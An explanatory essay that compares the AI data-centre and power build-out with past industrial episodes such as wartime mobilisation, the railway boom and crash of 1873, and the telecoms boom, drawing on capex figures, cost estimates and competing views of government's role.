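# AI infrastructure construction compared with past industrial mobilisations

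## What is being built, and the past episodes it is compared with

The AI build-out is the current construction of data centres, chip plants and power supply for artificial intelligence. Five American companies lead it: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Oracle (a seller of databases and cloud computing). The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run the largest data centres. Their combined capital expenditure, or spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, should pass $800 billion in 2026.

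Because the sums are so large, politicians, investors and historians have compared the build-out with earlier periods of heavy construction. Some compare it with the American war economy of 1940–45, others with the railways of the nineteenth century, the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, or the long growth of American power supply, heavy industry and highways after the Second World War. If the war is the right comparison, the government has reason to direct the work and pay for much of it. If the railways are, investors should expect heavy losses, though the country may still end up with something useful. The postwar comparison suggests decades of steady growth, much of it through electricity companies under public regulation.

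### The parts of an AI data centre and what they cost

A data centre is a building full of computers that people use over a network. AI data centres differ from older ones mainly in their chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once and so do the arithmetic for AI far faster than ordinary processors. The chips sit in servers, and the servers sit in cabinets called racks. A rack of ordinary servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack can draw well over 100. Moving air can't easily carry off that much heat, so operators increasingly pipe liquid coolant straight to the chips.

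The industry measures a data centre's size by the electricity it draws, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a September 2026 paper by the economist Van Nieuwerburgh for the Brookings Institution, estimates the cost of a representative 200-megawatt campus. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the power, leaving about 167 megawatts for the computers. At 142 kilowatts a rack, that is enough for about 1,170 racks of 72 GPUs each, or roughly 84,000 GPUs. Running continuously, the campus uses as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households.

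| Part | 200-megawatt campus | Per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, servers and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion |
| Building and cooling | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Power connection | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion |

About two-thirds of the $41 billion therefore goes on computing equipment. Alphabet's spending is divided similarly. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, quotes the company as putting about 65% of its third-quarter technical investment into servers and networking and 35% into data centres. Alphabet expects the servers and networking equipment to last six years and the data centres seven to forty.

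The power item covers substations, transmission upgrades and grid connections, but not power stations, which are an additional cost. It is the smallest item in the table and often the hardest to obtain. In a March 2026 draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh describes power as the main constraint on large training sites, since grid capacity and permits can take several years to secure.

Per-gigawatt figures are not always comparable. Van Nieuwerburgh divides by all the power the campus draws, but dividing by only the power that reaches the computers gives about $49 billion per gigawatt for the same campus. Some project prices also seem to leave out the computers. The March draft gives a price of around $30 billion for Hyperion, a Meta campus of about 2 GW. At the rates in the table, buildings and power for 2 GW would cost $26 billion and the complete campus $82 billion, so the $30 billion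 appears to cover only buildings and power.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a study by three Bank of Italy economists, describes the international supply chain for the chips, from design to server assembly. American companies do most of the design, led by Nvidia and followed by AMD and Broadcom. Asian companies, mainly TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, run most of the plants that make the chips, each of which costs tens of billions of dollars. Some plants in the United States have started production with subsidies under the Chips Act, a 2022 law. The memory that sits beside the processor comes from Micron, an American company, and from Asian makers. Firms such as Dell and Hewlett Packard then build the servers in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

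In 1943 the factories that made American bombers for the war were in Michigan and California, but most of the factories that make AI chips today are in Taiwan and South Korea. A good part of what Americans spend on a data centre therefore pays for work done abroad.

The March draft put American data centre capacity of all kinds at about 50 GW, with another 36 GW under construction. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated in September that developers will complete 183 GW by 2032 and a further 118 GW after that. Those figures rest partly on announced plans, which developers can drop at little cost.

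### What the hyperscalers spend

The capital expenditure of the five hyperscalers rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, by Van Nieuwerburgh's count, and he expects more than $800 billion in 2026. Spending at that level would exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. Results since his paper came out support the projection.

| Company | Latest quarter | Plan for 2026 |
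| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | $28.5 billion | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) |

Fitzgerald calculates that the first four companies together spent over $210 billion from July to September, 84% more than a year before, and plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives Microsoft's figure for the quarter. Oracle keeps a different financial year. *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives its quarterly figure, announced on September 10, and *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) gives its plan for the year. Together the plans total $810–835 billion, ignoring the mismatch of dates.

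The four companies' spending plans grew by at least $80 billion between January and July, then fell slightly in October when Microsoft cut its own by $5 billion. Microsoft blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Some of the earlier growth came from higher prices. Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the main reason was more expensive memory chips (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*), so most of the extra $20 billion bought no extra computing.

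For 2027 Amazon has promised only to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet to "increase significantly". Analysts supply the numbers:

- The bank Jefferies put the market consensus for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $1.04 trillion on November 5, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).
- Goldman Sachs forecast $1.2 trillion in September for the five largest American hyperscalers, according to the Emirati newspaper البيان's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026).
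- Melissa Otto of S&P Global also expects $1.2 trillion, up from $790 billion in 2026, in figures from Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.
- The research firm TrendForce adds four Chinese companies to the American five and expects more than $1.5 trillion, against $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

These forecasts agree more than they seem to, since most of the gap between them comes from how many companies each one counts. But analysts rely on the same company statements, so the forecasts are not independent evidence. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause.

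Hyperscaler spending is also an imperfect measure of the build-out. Some of it goes to other things. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites, and its cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the latest quarter. As Carpinelli and colleagues point out, the cloud companies do not separate AI from ordinary computing. They also build all over the world, and roughly half of global capacity is in the United States. The measure also misses part of the build-out. Meta will put up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and then rent the finished sites, so outside investors will fund most of the construction. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, very little of which has yet appeared as capital expenditure.

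### The earlier episodes

American companies had laid track since about 1830, but the main period of railway construction ran from the end of the Civil War in 1865 to about 1890. In those years the network grew from about 35,000 miles to more than 160,000. Private investors, many of them European, supplied most of the money, and the federal government helped with large grants of public land.

Electrification followed, from about 1905 to 1925. Fewer than one in ten American homes had electricity in 1907, and about half had it by 1925. Over the same period, factories replaced steam engines and belts with electric motors.

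The war economy began in May 1940, when President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year, and ended with Japan's surrender in 1945. American factories built about 300,000 military aircraft in that time. From February 1942 the car industry made no cars for civilians.

The postwar expansion lasted from 1946 to 1973, with that year's oil shock as the usual end point. Electricity companies raised their output about eightfold, heavy industry grew with them, and from 1956 the federal government paid for most of the Interstate highway system.

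The telecoms boom ran from 1996, when Congress opened local telephone markets to competition, to 2001. New and old companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for internet traffic, which grew more slowly than they had told investors it would. WorldCom, one of the largest of these companies, went bankrupt in 2002. Van Nieuwerburgh ends the episode in 2003, so his period includes part of the slump. He compares AI construction with railways, electrification, highways and telecoms, but not with the war economy.

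### Three ways to organise a build-up

The episodes fall into three types, based on who decided what to build and who paid for the mistakes. Size and dates are a poor guide to either.

In a mobilisation, the state sets the goal, pays for much of the capacity and buys the output. From 1940 a US agency, the Defense Plant Corporation, paid for factories and leased them to companies. Ford ran the Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit, but the government owned it. The armed forces bought what the factories made, and the War Production Board, set up in January 1942, decided who got steel, copper and aluminium. A manufacturer in this position hardly needs to forecast demand, because the state has already placed the order, and taxpayers bear the loss if the state orders the wrong thing.

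Under regulated expansion, an electricity company, for example, gets a monopoly in its territory, and in return it must supply every customer there at prices that a state commission approves. The commission sets prices to cover running costs plus a return on invested capital, so the company can build ahead of demand with some confidence. It also has a motive to build, since more capital earns more return. If it builds too much, customers bear most of the cost through their bills, unless the commission refuses to let the company charge for the surplus. American states began adopting this system in 1907, and electricity and telephone service grew under it after the war.

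In an investment boom, private investors bet on future demand and bear the loss if it does not come. Companies have no duty to build, and nobody adds up their plans, so several may each build for the same customers. Of the past episodes compared here, the telecoms boom fits this description most closely.

Most real episodes are mixtures of different types. The railways were an investment boom that also received public land, and the postwar expansion combined regulated electricity companies with a government-run highway programme. The present build-out is mixed too. The hyperscalers and their lenders are in an investment boom, while many of the electricity companies that connect them work under the old regulated system, which includes a duty to serve. Chip plants in the United States receive public money, as war plants did, though the government does not buy most of what they make. A past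 episode that is a good comparison for the data centres may therefore be a poor one for the power lines.

### Four views of the comparison

There are four competing views of the AI build-out. The first is that it needs a national mobilisation, because private companies will not build enough, or fast enough, without the government's money and powers. The second is that it is an investment boom, like the railways, that will probably end in a crash but may leave something useful behind. The third is that the postwar expansion is a better model, because electricity is the scarce resource and the country has expanded its supply on a huge scale before. The fourth is that no past episode is a good guide, because short-lived chips, a few very rich buyers and a technology with an uncertain future have never been combined before.

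People who hold these views disagree on questions that evidence can at least partly settle. They disagree about how large the build-out is relative to the economy that has to pay for it, and whether companies today can build plants and power lines at anything like the speed of 1942. They also disagree about how much of the spending will be wasted, whose money will be lost, and what will still be useful when the spending stops, given that two-thirds of the cost of a new data centre is computing equipment. Another disagreement is whether the conditions behind the earlier efforts still exist, namely spare workers, a government with the power to direct industry, and a public willing to put up with the disruption.

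## The view that AI needs a national mobilisation

Some people who call the AI build-out a mobilisation mean that it already is one, while others mean that the government ought to make it one. Whether it already is one depends on who sets the goal, who pays and who buys the output. The case for a government mobilisation rests on arguments about China, electricity and what private companies can't do alone.

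### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in June 2024 in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He described AI as an industrial process in which each new model needs a bigger cluster (a group of chips working on one job), and bigger clusters soon need new power stations and then new chip plants. He expected private companies to start this construction, since every tenfold increase in AI investment had so far earned its cost back.

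He also thought that, for national security, the clusters should be in the United States or a close ally. They might one day run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and a foreign host could steal the models or seize the buildings. He worried less about chip plants, comparing chip production abroad to foreign uranium deposits and data centres abroad to nuclear bombs stored there.

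He compared AI investment with what governments had raised in the past. By his figures, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo Moon programme each reached 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, or about $100 billion a year today. AI investment of $1 trillion a year would be about 3%. In the Second World War, Britain and Japan borrowed over 100% of GDP and the United States over 60%, which would be more than $17 trillion now. Those are totals for a whole war, so they don't compare directly with a yearly figure, and the borrowers were states that could tax people to repay the debt. Two of his peacetime precedents, the British railways of the 1840s and the telecoms boom, were private.

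He argued that the obstacles to building in America were "entirely self-made". A 100 GW cluster would take more than a fifth of American electricity production, but he calculated that about 1,200 new gas wells could fuel it. Forty rigs could drill those wells in under a year, and the power plants would cost about $100 billion. He blamed climate commitments, slow permits, environmental reviews and utility regulation for making such a project look impossible.

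He mostly wanted to let companies build, with the federal government overriding states and regulators where necessary. He acknowledged that the largest cluster might require a national consortium, but he did not ask the state to pay for data centres or buy what they produce. His "industrial mobilization" was mainly a private boom with the legal obstacles removed.

### How his forecasts have fared

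Aschenbrenner extended two trends. The computing power of the largest training clusters, which companies use to create new models, was about tripling each year, and he assumed that total investment would double each year. He counted chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a GPU launched in 2022) that would give the same computing power. The last column of the table compares AI's worldwide electricity use with American production, for scale.

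| Year (approximate) | Chips in largest cluster | Power of largest cluster | World AI investment | AI power use as share of US electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% |

He was almost exactly right about the largest cluster of 2026. The research group Epoch AI tracks sites with satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Tennessee, is next at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July.

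His forecast of $500 billion in AI investment worldwide in 2026 was too low. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $515 billion between January and September, by Fitzgerald's count. The five hyperscalers' planned spending for this year would exceed his forecast even if a third of it had nothing to do with AI. He also wrote that investment could pass $1 trillion in 2027, and Fitzgerald now thinks those four companies alone will probably spend that much.

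The electricity figure is harder to check because nobody meters AI separately. American data centres of all kinds used 312.6 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 7% of national production, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity*. AI accounts for only part of that, but Aschenbrenner's 5% also covers AI outside the United States, so his estimate looks about right.

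Aschenbrenner also expected AI to take about a quarter of TSMC's most advanced chip production in 2026, up from 5–10% in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took about 12% of advanced chip production in 2025, which is roughly in line with his forecast. They also took more than 90% of the specialised memory and of the packaging that joins memory to processor, which he had named as the tightest constraints in the near term.

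His figures for 2028 look much less secure. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW that year, compared with his figure of 10 GW. Epoch AI only lists sites where construction has started, so bigger ones may still appear, and companies may learn to train one model across several sites. Still, construction of a 10 GW campus would have to start very soon for it to be ready in 2028.

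Private companies have matched or beaten Aschenbrenner's forecasts without a mobilisation, which weakens the argument that they will not build enough on their own, at least for the sums spent so far. The next few years may be harder. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, at $62 billion over the past twelve months, down 70% in a year. Aschenbrenner's forecast of $2 trillion for 2028 would be more than twice what the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

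### What the government has done, and what OpenAI asked for

Officials took up the wartime comparison soon after Aschenbrenner. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright made a similar call in July 2025. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both proposals.

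President Trump went further in November 2025 with an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort to use AI in science. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its contents are more modest. Trump told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform, where researchers can train models and let AI programs run experiments. The department had 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem, "subject to available appropriations". Scientific American pointed out that Trump set no budget.

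In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), he places the mission in a tradition of "national mobilizations". Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, it would be about a twentieth of the Manhattan Project's peak year as Aschenbrenner scales it to today's economy. The hyperscalers spend $5 billion every two or three days. According to the American Institute of Physics, the largest of the 278 research projects chosen that month gets $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total for all of them. The think tank IFP found that most of the Energy Department's Genesis awards come out of its ordinary budget.

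In the war, the government paid for factories and let companies run them. Under Genesis, some of the support goes to the government instead. Member companies and institutions have promised the mission more than $800 million in computing time, access to models, expertise and cash, according to the Department of Energy.

The build-out is therefore not a mobilisation by the definition used here. No public body sets a target for data centres or buys most of their output, and private companies own most of the machines. Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The Genesis Mission is a research programme, although it is described in the language of the war.

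OpenAI has asked for something closer to a real mobilisation, at least for electricity. Lehane (2025), its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Kratsios that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW. He called the difference an "electron gap" and proposed a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. OpenAI publicly described this as "an ambitious national project".

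Lehane wanted the government to speed up permits, environmental reviews and grid connections. He also wanted it to offer loans, loan guarantees and grants to makers of materials and grid equipment, and to create a national reserve of copper, aluminium and rare earths. He asked Congress to extend a tax credit for chip plants to AI servers and data centres, which would help OpenAI directly. He suggested that some of the money come from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and finance industry for national defence.

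His letter also gives reasons to doubt that the barriers are entirely self-imposed. Critical electrical equipment often takes more than two years to arrive, and a few foreign suppliers dominate the supply of several of the metals. OpenAI's own construction plans for the next five years would need an estimated 20% of the country's existing workers in trades such as specialised electrical work, and faster permits would not increase the number of those workers. If shortages of equipment and workers are holding projects up, the case for public money is stronger than Aschenbrenner allowed.

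### What a Manhattan Project for AI could buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI what a government project on the scale of past ones might achieve. They neither recommend nor predict such a project. They assume that the government starts one, pools the chips that private companies own, and spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. For the Manhattan Project that is 0.4%, or $122 billion a year today. For Apollo they use NASA's whole budget, which peaked at 0.8%, or $244 billion.

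The first calculation uses the larger budget, $244 billion a year for three years. It assumes that 80% of the money goes to computing hardware and that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. If the chips then ran at 40% of full speed for 100 days, they would carry out about 1.2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations.

As a check, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers. That gives about $230 billion of hardware a year, which adds up to 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Their final estimate is 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. On earlier trends, that scale would have been reached around two years later.

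The estimate of 27 million chips therefore assumes spending at Apollo's share of GDP. The same method gives about half as much computing at the Manhattan Project's share.

Berg and Ho next asked whether the country could power so many chips in one place. They assumed that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and that cooling and other overheads add a tenth to the power needed. On those assumptions the project would need 7.4 GW, more than the average demand of New York City. Developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. Berg and Ho estimated that the plants would cost about $8 billion and concluded that chips would run short before power did.

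The 7.4 GW figure now looks low. Epoch AI later estimated that Meta's Hyperion campus will have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.6 GW in 2028. At that ratio, 27 million would need about 12 GW.

Money matters less to this argument than it did when Berg and Ho wrote in July 2025. In 2026 the hyperscalers plan to spend more than three times the $244 billion, and by early that year chip makers had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A national project would mostly take over computing that companies already own or have ordered. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing and move progress forward by about a year.

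They also list reasons the project could fall short. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project, but it would also cut off the chips. Extra demand would push up prices, and companies need time for test runs before they risk a very large one.

### A War Production Board for AI

If the government's main contribution would be to coordinate, the Manhattan Project may be the wrong model. Kwon and Jensen want a "second Manhattan Project", with Army Reserve and National Guard units helping to build data centres and power plants in short bursts. But they also point out that the original project put scientists in secluded laboratories, while AI companies already know the mathematics and need chips, power and a wide network of firms. That is closer to the problem the War Production Board faced.

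In the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham, a political science graduate of San Diego State University, proposes a National AGI Consortium that borrows from three earlier bodies. Like the War Production Board, it would put executives in charge and back private operators with public money. Like DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, it would award competitive contracts and keep a small staff. Its rules would come from SEMATECH, a research group that fourteen American chip companies formed in the 1980s. The companies and the Defense Department each paid half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and in 1994 its board decided to stop taking federal money.

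Pham's consortium would coordinate energy permits, grid connections and shared computing. It would also run competitive procurement and pay for research that no single company has reason to fund, such as safety tests. Private members would hold most of the board seats and match the federal money. Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years.

Pham's consortium would have far less power than the original War Production Board, which could stop a company from making civilian goods. The consortium could not ration chips or turbines. SEMATECH is also a small precedent for construction on this scale, since its yearly budget would pay for about 5 megawatts of data centre at current prices.

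One of the three objections Pham answers comes from libertarians, who argue that officials lack the knowledge to allocate capital well and distort markets when they pick winners. He replies that the consortium would create the conditions for companies to compete and let the market choose the winners. It would clear permits, underwrite infrastructure that private lenders won't finance over long periods, and guarantee demand through government purchases. This is a good answer for permits, since an official can speed up a grid connection without knowing which AI company will succeed. It works less well for guaranteed demand, because someone has to decide how much computing to buy, and of what kind. The wartime government could decide that about bombers because it was going to use them, whereas most customers for AI are businesses and the public.

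Conservative critics accept the rivalry with China but expect waste. They point to the Chips Act, where extra conditions and permit rules slowed funding and raised costs. Pham agrees about the Chips Act, and would release money only as projects meet milestones. He would also have independent auditors check the spending.

The objection he takes most seriously is rent-seeking, where companies and lobbyists capture a public programme for their own benefit. He relies on competitive contracts, audits, Defense Department oversight and the five-year renewal to limit it, and argues that the remaining risk is smaller than the risk of losing to China. But he also wants the consortium to last, so he designs it to please Congress. Infrastructure money would go to states with large utilities, procurement to districts that already depend on defence contracts, and research money to universities in most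 states. He cites as a model the nineteenth-century railway grants and protective tariffs, which survived for two generations because their designers secured the support of members of Congress whose voters gained from them. A programme built that way would be hard to end after five years, even if it were no longer useful.

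## The view that this is an investment boom like the railways

Pham admired the railway grants because they lasted, but most people who compare AI with the railways are thinking of the private investors. They see the same pattern in both cases: rival investors rush into a new technology and together build more than its customers will pay for. Some companies can't pay their debts, lenders get nervous and construction stops, but trains keep running on the track that was built. EconoFact, an American economics website, describes the usual ending as a collapse in investment to more normal levels, with steep falls in share prices and financial distress among the companies that overinvested.

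David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, used the comparison as praise when he told a G20 meeting in September 2026 that only the railways of the 1800s matched the AI build-out in scale. He put American AI investment at about $800 billion in 2026 and $1.4 trillion in 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *US AI Infrastructure Investment Set To Surpass $1.4 Trillion Next Year* (2026). Those figures are higher than the analysts' forecasts for the hyperscalers, perhaps because he counted more companies. He called the build-out "a new industrial revolution" that could bring back manufacturing and modernise the electricity grid.

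### The boom that ended in 1873

The historian Liaquat Ahamed draws the opposite lesson from the same railways. In June 2026 he published a book on the crash of 1873, and he set out the parallel with AI in a Fortune essay, *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026).

Between 1865 and 1872 the American railway network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles. The stock market was too small to pay for this, so companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds. A company can skip the dividend on its shares in a bad year, but it has to pay the interest on its bonds. A railway with a lot of bond debt could therefore go bankrupt in a downturn that a railway financed mostly by shares would have survived.

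Many lines never had enough traffic. Companies built duplicate routes and laid much of the new track in thinly settled states such as Michigan and Wisconsin. By the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends. That December a banker, James Lees, complained of "railroads through deserts—beginning nowhere and ending nowhere", as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *How One Robber Baron's Gamble on Railroads Brought Down His Bank*.

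European investors were also pulling back. War between France and Prussia had disrupted their markets from 1870. News broke in 1872 that the Union Pacific railway had used a shell company, Crédit Mobilier, to inflate its building costs and collect more subsidy. The Rothschilds, who ran the world's largest bank, would take American railway bonds only with a government guarantee, which Congress would never have granted.

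Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. Ahamed estimates that this equals more than $1 trillion today, relative to the size of the world economy. By early 1873 Cooke had raised $14 million, and workers had laid less than a third of the track. He covered the shortfall with his own bank's deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time but the railway would need years to repay. In 1872 one of his partners had already called this cruel to the depositors, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Crisis Chronicles* (2016), a New York Federal Reserve blog post.

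On 18 September 1873 the big New York banks stopped lending to Cooke, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. Within two years a third of all railway bonds had stopped paying interest, and track-laying had fallen from 7,500 miles in 1872 to 1,600 in 1875. According to Smithsonian magazine, 121 railways and 18,000 other businesses failed. The Freedman's Savings Bank, which held the savings of many formerly enslaved people, also failed, because Cooke's brother had lent out its money to support the family firm.

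Historians agree less about the slump that followed the crash of 1873. Estimates of peak unemployment range from about 8% to 14%. *My Review of Liaquat Ahmed's "1873"* (Shulmaven, 2026) argues that Ahamed confuses depression with deflation, since prices fell for years but output did not collapse. Liberty Street Economics discusses whether the government prolonged the slump. In 1874 President Grant vetoed a bill that would have put more money into circulation, and in 1875 Congress committed the country to returning to the gold standard. Overbuilding explains the crash better than it explains the length of the slump, so an AI crash of the same size could do less damage if the government responded better.

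### Ahamed's warning about AI

Ahamed thinks two things changed in the months before he wrote. First, companies kept raising their spending plans, which pushed them towards borrowing. They may know that together they are building too much, but each keeps spending because it believes the winners will earn enormous rewards. Second, war in the Middle East unsettled credit markets, as the war of 1870 had, and threatened investment from the Gulf. He thinks one of the AI start-ups could run out of money, or Oracle could have to cut back sharply, and that either event could set off a loss of confidence like that of 1873.

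The largest companies could still raise money easily in the autumn. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by borrowing in the third quarter, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds on October 29, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations* (Ehsan, 2026). But Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% that same day, after it reported its results.

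Ahamed does not expect a crash to end AI, just as the panic of 1873 did not end the railways. That panic set the network back by about five years, and two more booms followed, each ending in a bust. On the podcast Keen On, he gives the advice in the episode's title, *Be optimistic about the boom, but don't buy the stock*. The advice about the stock is open to doubt. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) summarises research on past surges in industry share prices, which found that a sharp rise makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily mean lower average returns.

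### How a bubble could be worth having

In the hopeful version of this view, a crash comes but the country still ends up better off. Its best-known theorist is the economist Carlota Perez, whose *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* appeared in 2002. She holds that each technological revolution takes 50 to 60 years and has two halves. In the first, financial speculators pay for new infrastructure and inflate a bubble. A crash then forces governments to regulate and sends capital towards practical uses, and in the second half the technology spreads through the whole economy (summarised in Technology Magazine's *What Is Carlota Perez's Deployment Framework?* (2026)). The losses help it spread, because when the owners of a network go bankrupt, the next owners get it cheaply and can charge less for using it, as happened with optical fibre after 2001.

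Carlota Perez said in 2025 that all past cycles had brought crashes and that the present "is no different", according to her website. But the site also carries a comparison of AI with plastic, which spread the petrochemical age everywhere but did not start it. If AI is likewise a late product of the computer revolution, that revolution's big crash may already have come in 2000, and Perez's theory gives no clear reason to expect another. The theory predicts a crash still to come only if AI is a revolution of its own.

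Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, partners in an investment firm, go further than Perez in *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation* (2024). They separate harmful bubbles, such as the American mortgage boom of the 2000s, from what they call inflection bubbles, in which investors bet that the future will be very different from the past. An inflection bubble helps because it gets people to build things that depend on each other at the same time. The internet businesses of the 1990s supported each other in a way no single company could have arranged. Internet providers and search engines made online shops a better investment, the shops bought advertising, the advertising paid for free websites, and the websites gave people a reason to pay for internet access.

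Ben Thompson's Stratechery essay *The Benefits of Bubbles* (November 2025) applies both theories to AI. Thompson expects a crash, but he also thinks start-ups with new kinds of chips and chip-making machines are getting money they would not have found ten years earlier. His main worry is that AI chips wear out or fall behind within about five years, so they can't be put to later use as cheap leftover fibre was. The pause after 1873 lasted about that long. He puts his hopes in chip plants and, above all, power stations.

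Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) points out that Hobart and Huber define bubbles in a way that helps make their claim true. An investor in the middle of a boom can't easily tell an inflection bubble from the harmful kind. According to The New Atlantis' *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, they also argue that a few huge successes more than pay for all the collapses. This claim needs figures to support it. Hobart told Thompson that the book is "an exhortation".

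Figures for the railways support the hopeful version of this view. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) compares how much railways improved each county's access to customers and suppliers with the growth of its manufacturing. American factories were using fewer workers and materials than would have been worthwhile, partly because credit was scarce. When a railway gave them a reason to expand, each extra dollar of inputs produced more than a dollar of goods. Most of that gain went to people who did not own the railway.

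Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the $8 billion of capital in the railways in 1890 earned society 48% a year, and that the railways kept only 7% of that gain. The owners' share comes to about 3.4% a year on their capital, when the average mortgage rate was 8%. The two companies that built the first transcontinental railway did better, and would have earned an estimated 8–13% a year even without federal help.

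The 48% return amounts to $3.8 billion a year, a quarter or more of the country's output in 1890. Hornbeck and Rotemberg get a loss that large from removing the railways only by assuming that far fewer people would then have lived in the United States. With the population held fixed, they put the loss at 5.5% of output, on top of the 2.7% in transport savings that the historian Robert Fogel had estimated in 1964. That would bring the return down to roughly 14%, still about four times what the owners received.

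The railways benefited society much more than they benefited their investors. Whether AI will do the same depends on whether cheap computing lets other businesses expand as cheap freight did, and nobody has comparable evidence on that yet.

The public also carried some of the railways' risk, so they are an imperfect example of private investors losing money for everyone's benefit. Besides the land grants, the government gave the transcontinental companies 30-year loans at low interest. In towns with a single line, the companies could then charge up to twice as much per unit of weight as on longer, competitive routes. In 1887 Congress created a regulator to stop this price discrimination, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). The commentary appeared after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee for AI financing, a suggestion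 she soon softened.

### The reply that today's builders are profitable

In the first nine months of 2026, the five hyperscalers spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and took in $542.9 billion from their operations, by Ehsan's count. This was the first time spending had been larger in data going back to 2011. It weakens what had been a strong and common objection to the railway comparison, that Cooke was spending his depositors' money while Microsoft and Alphabet are spending their own profits.

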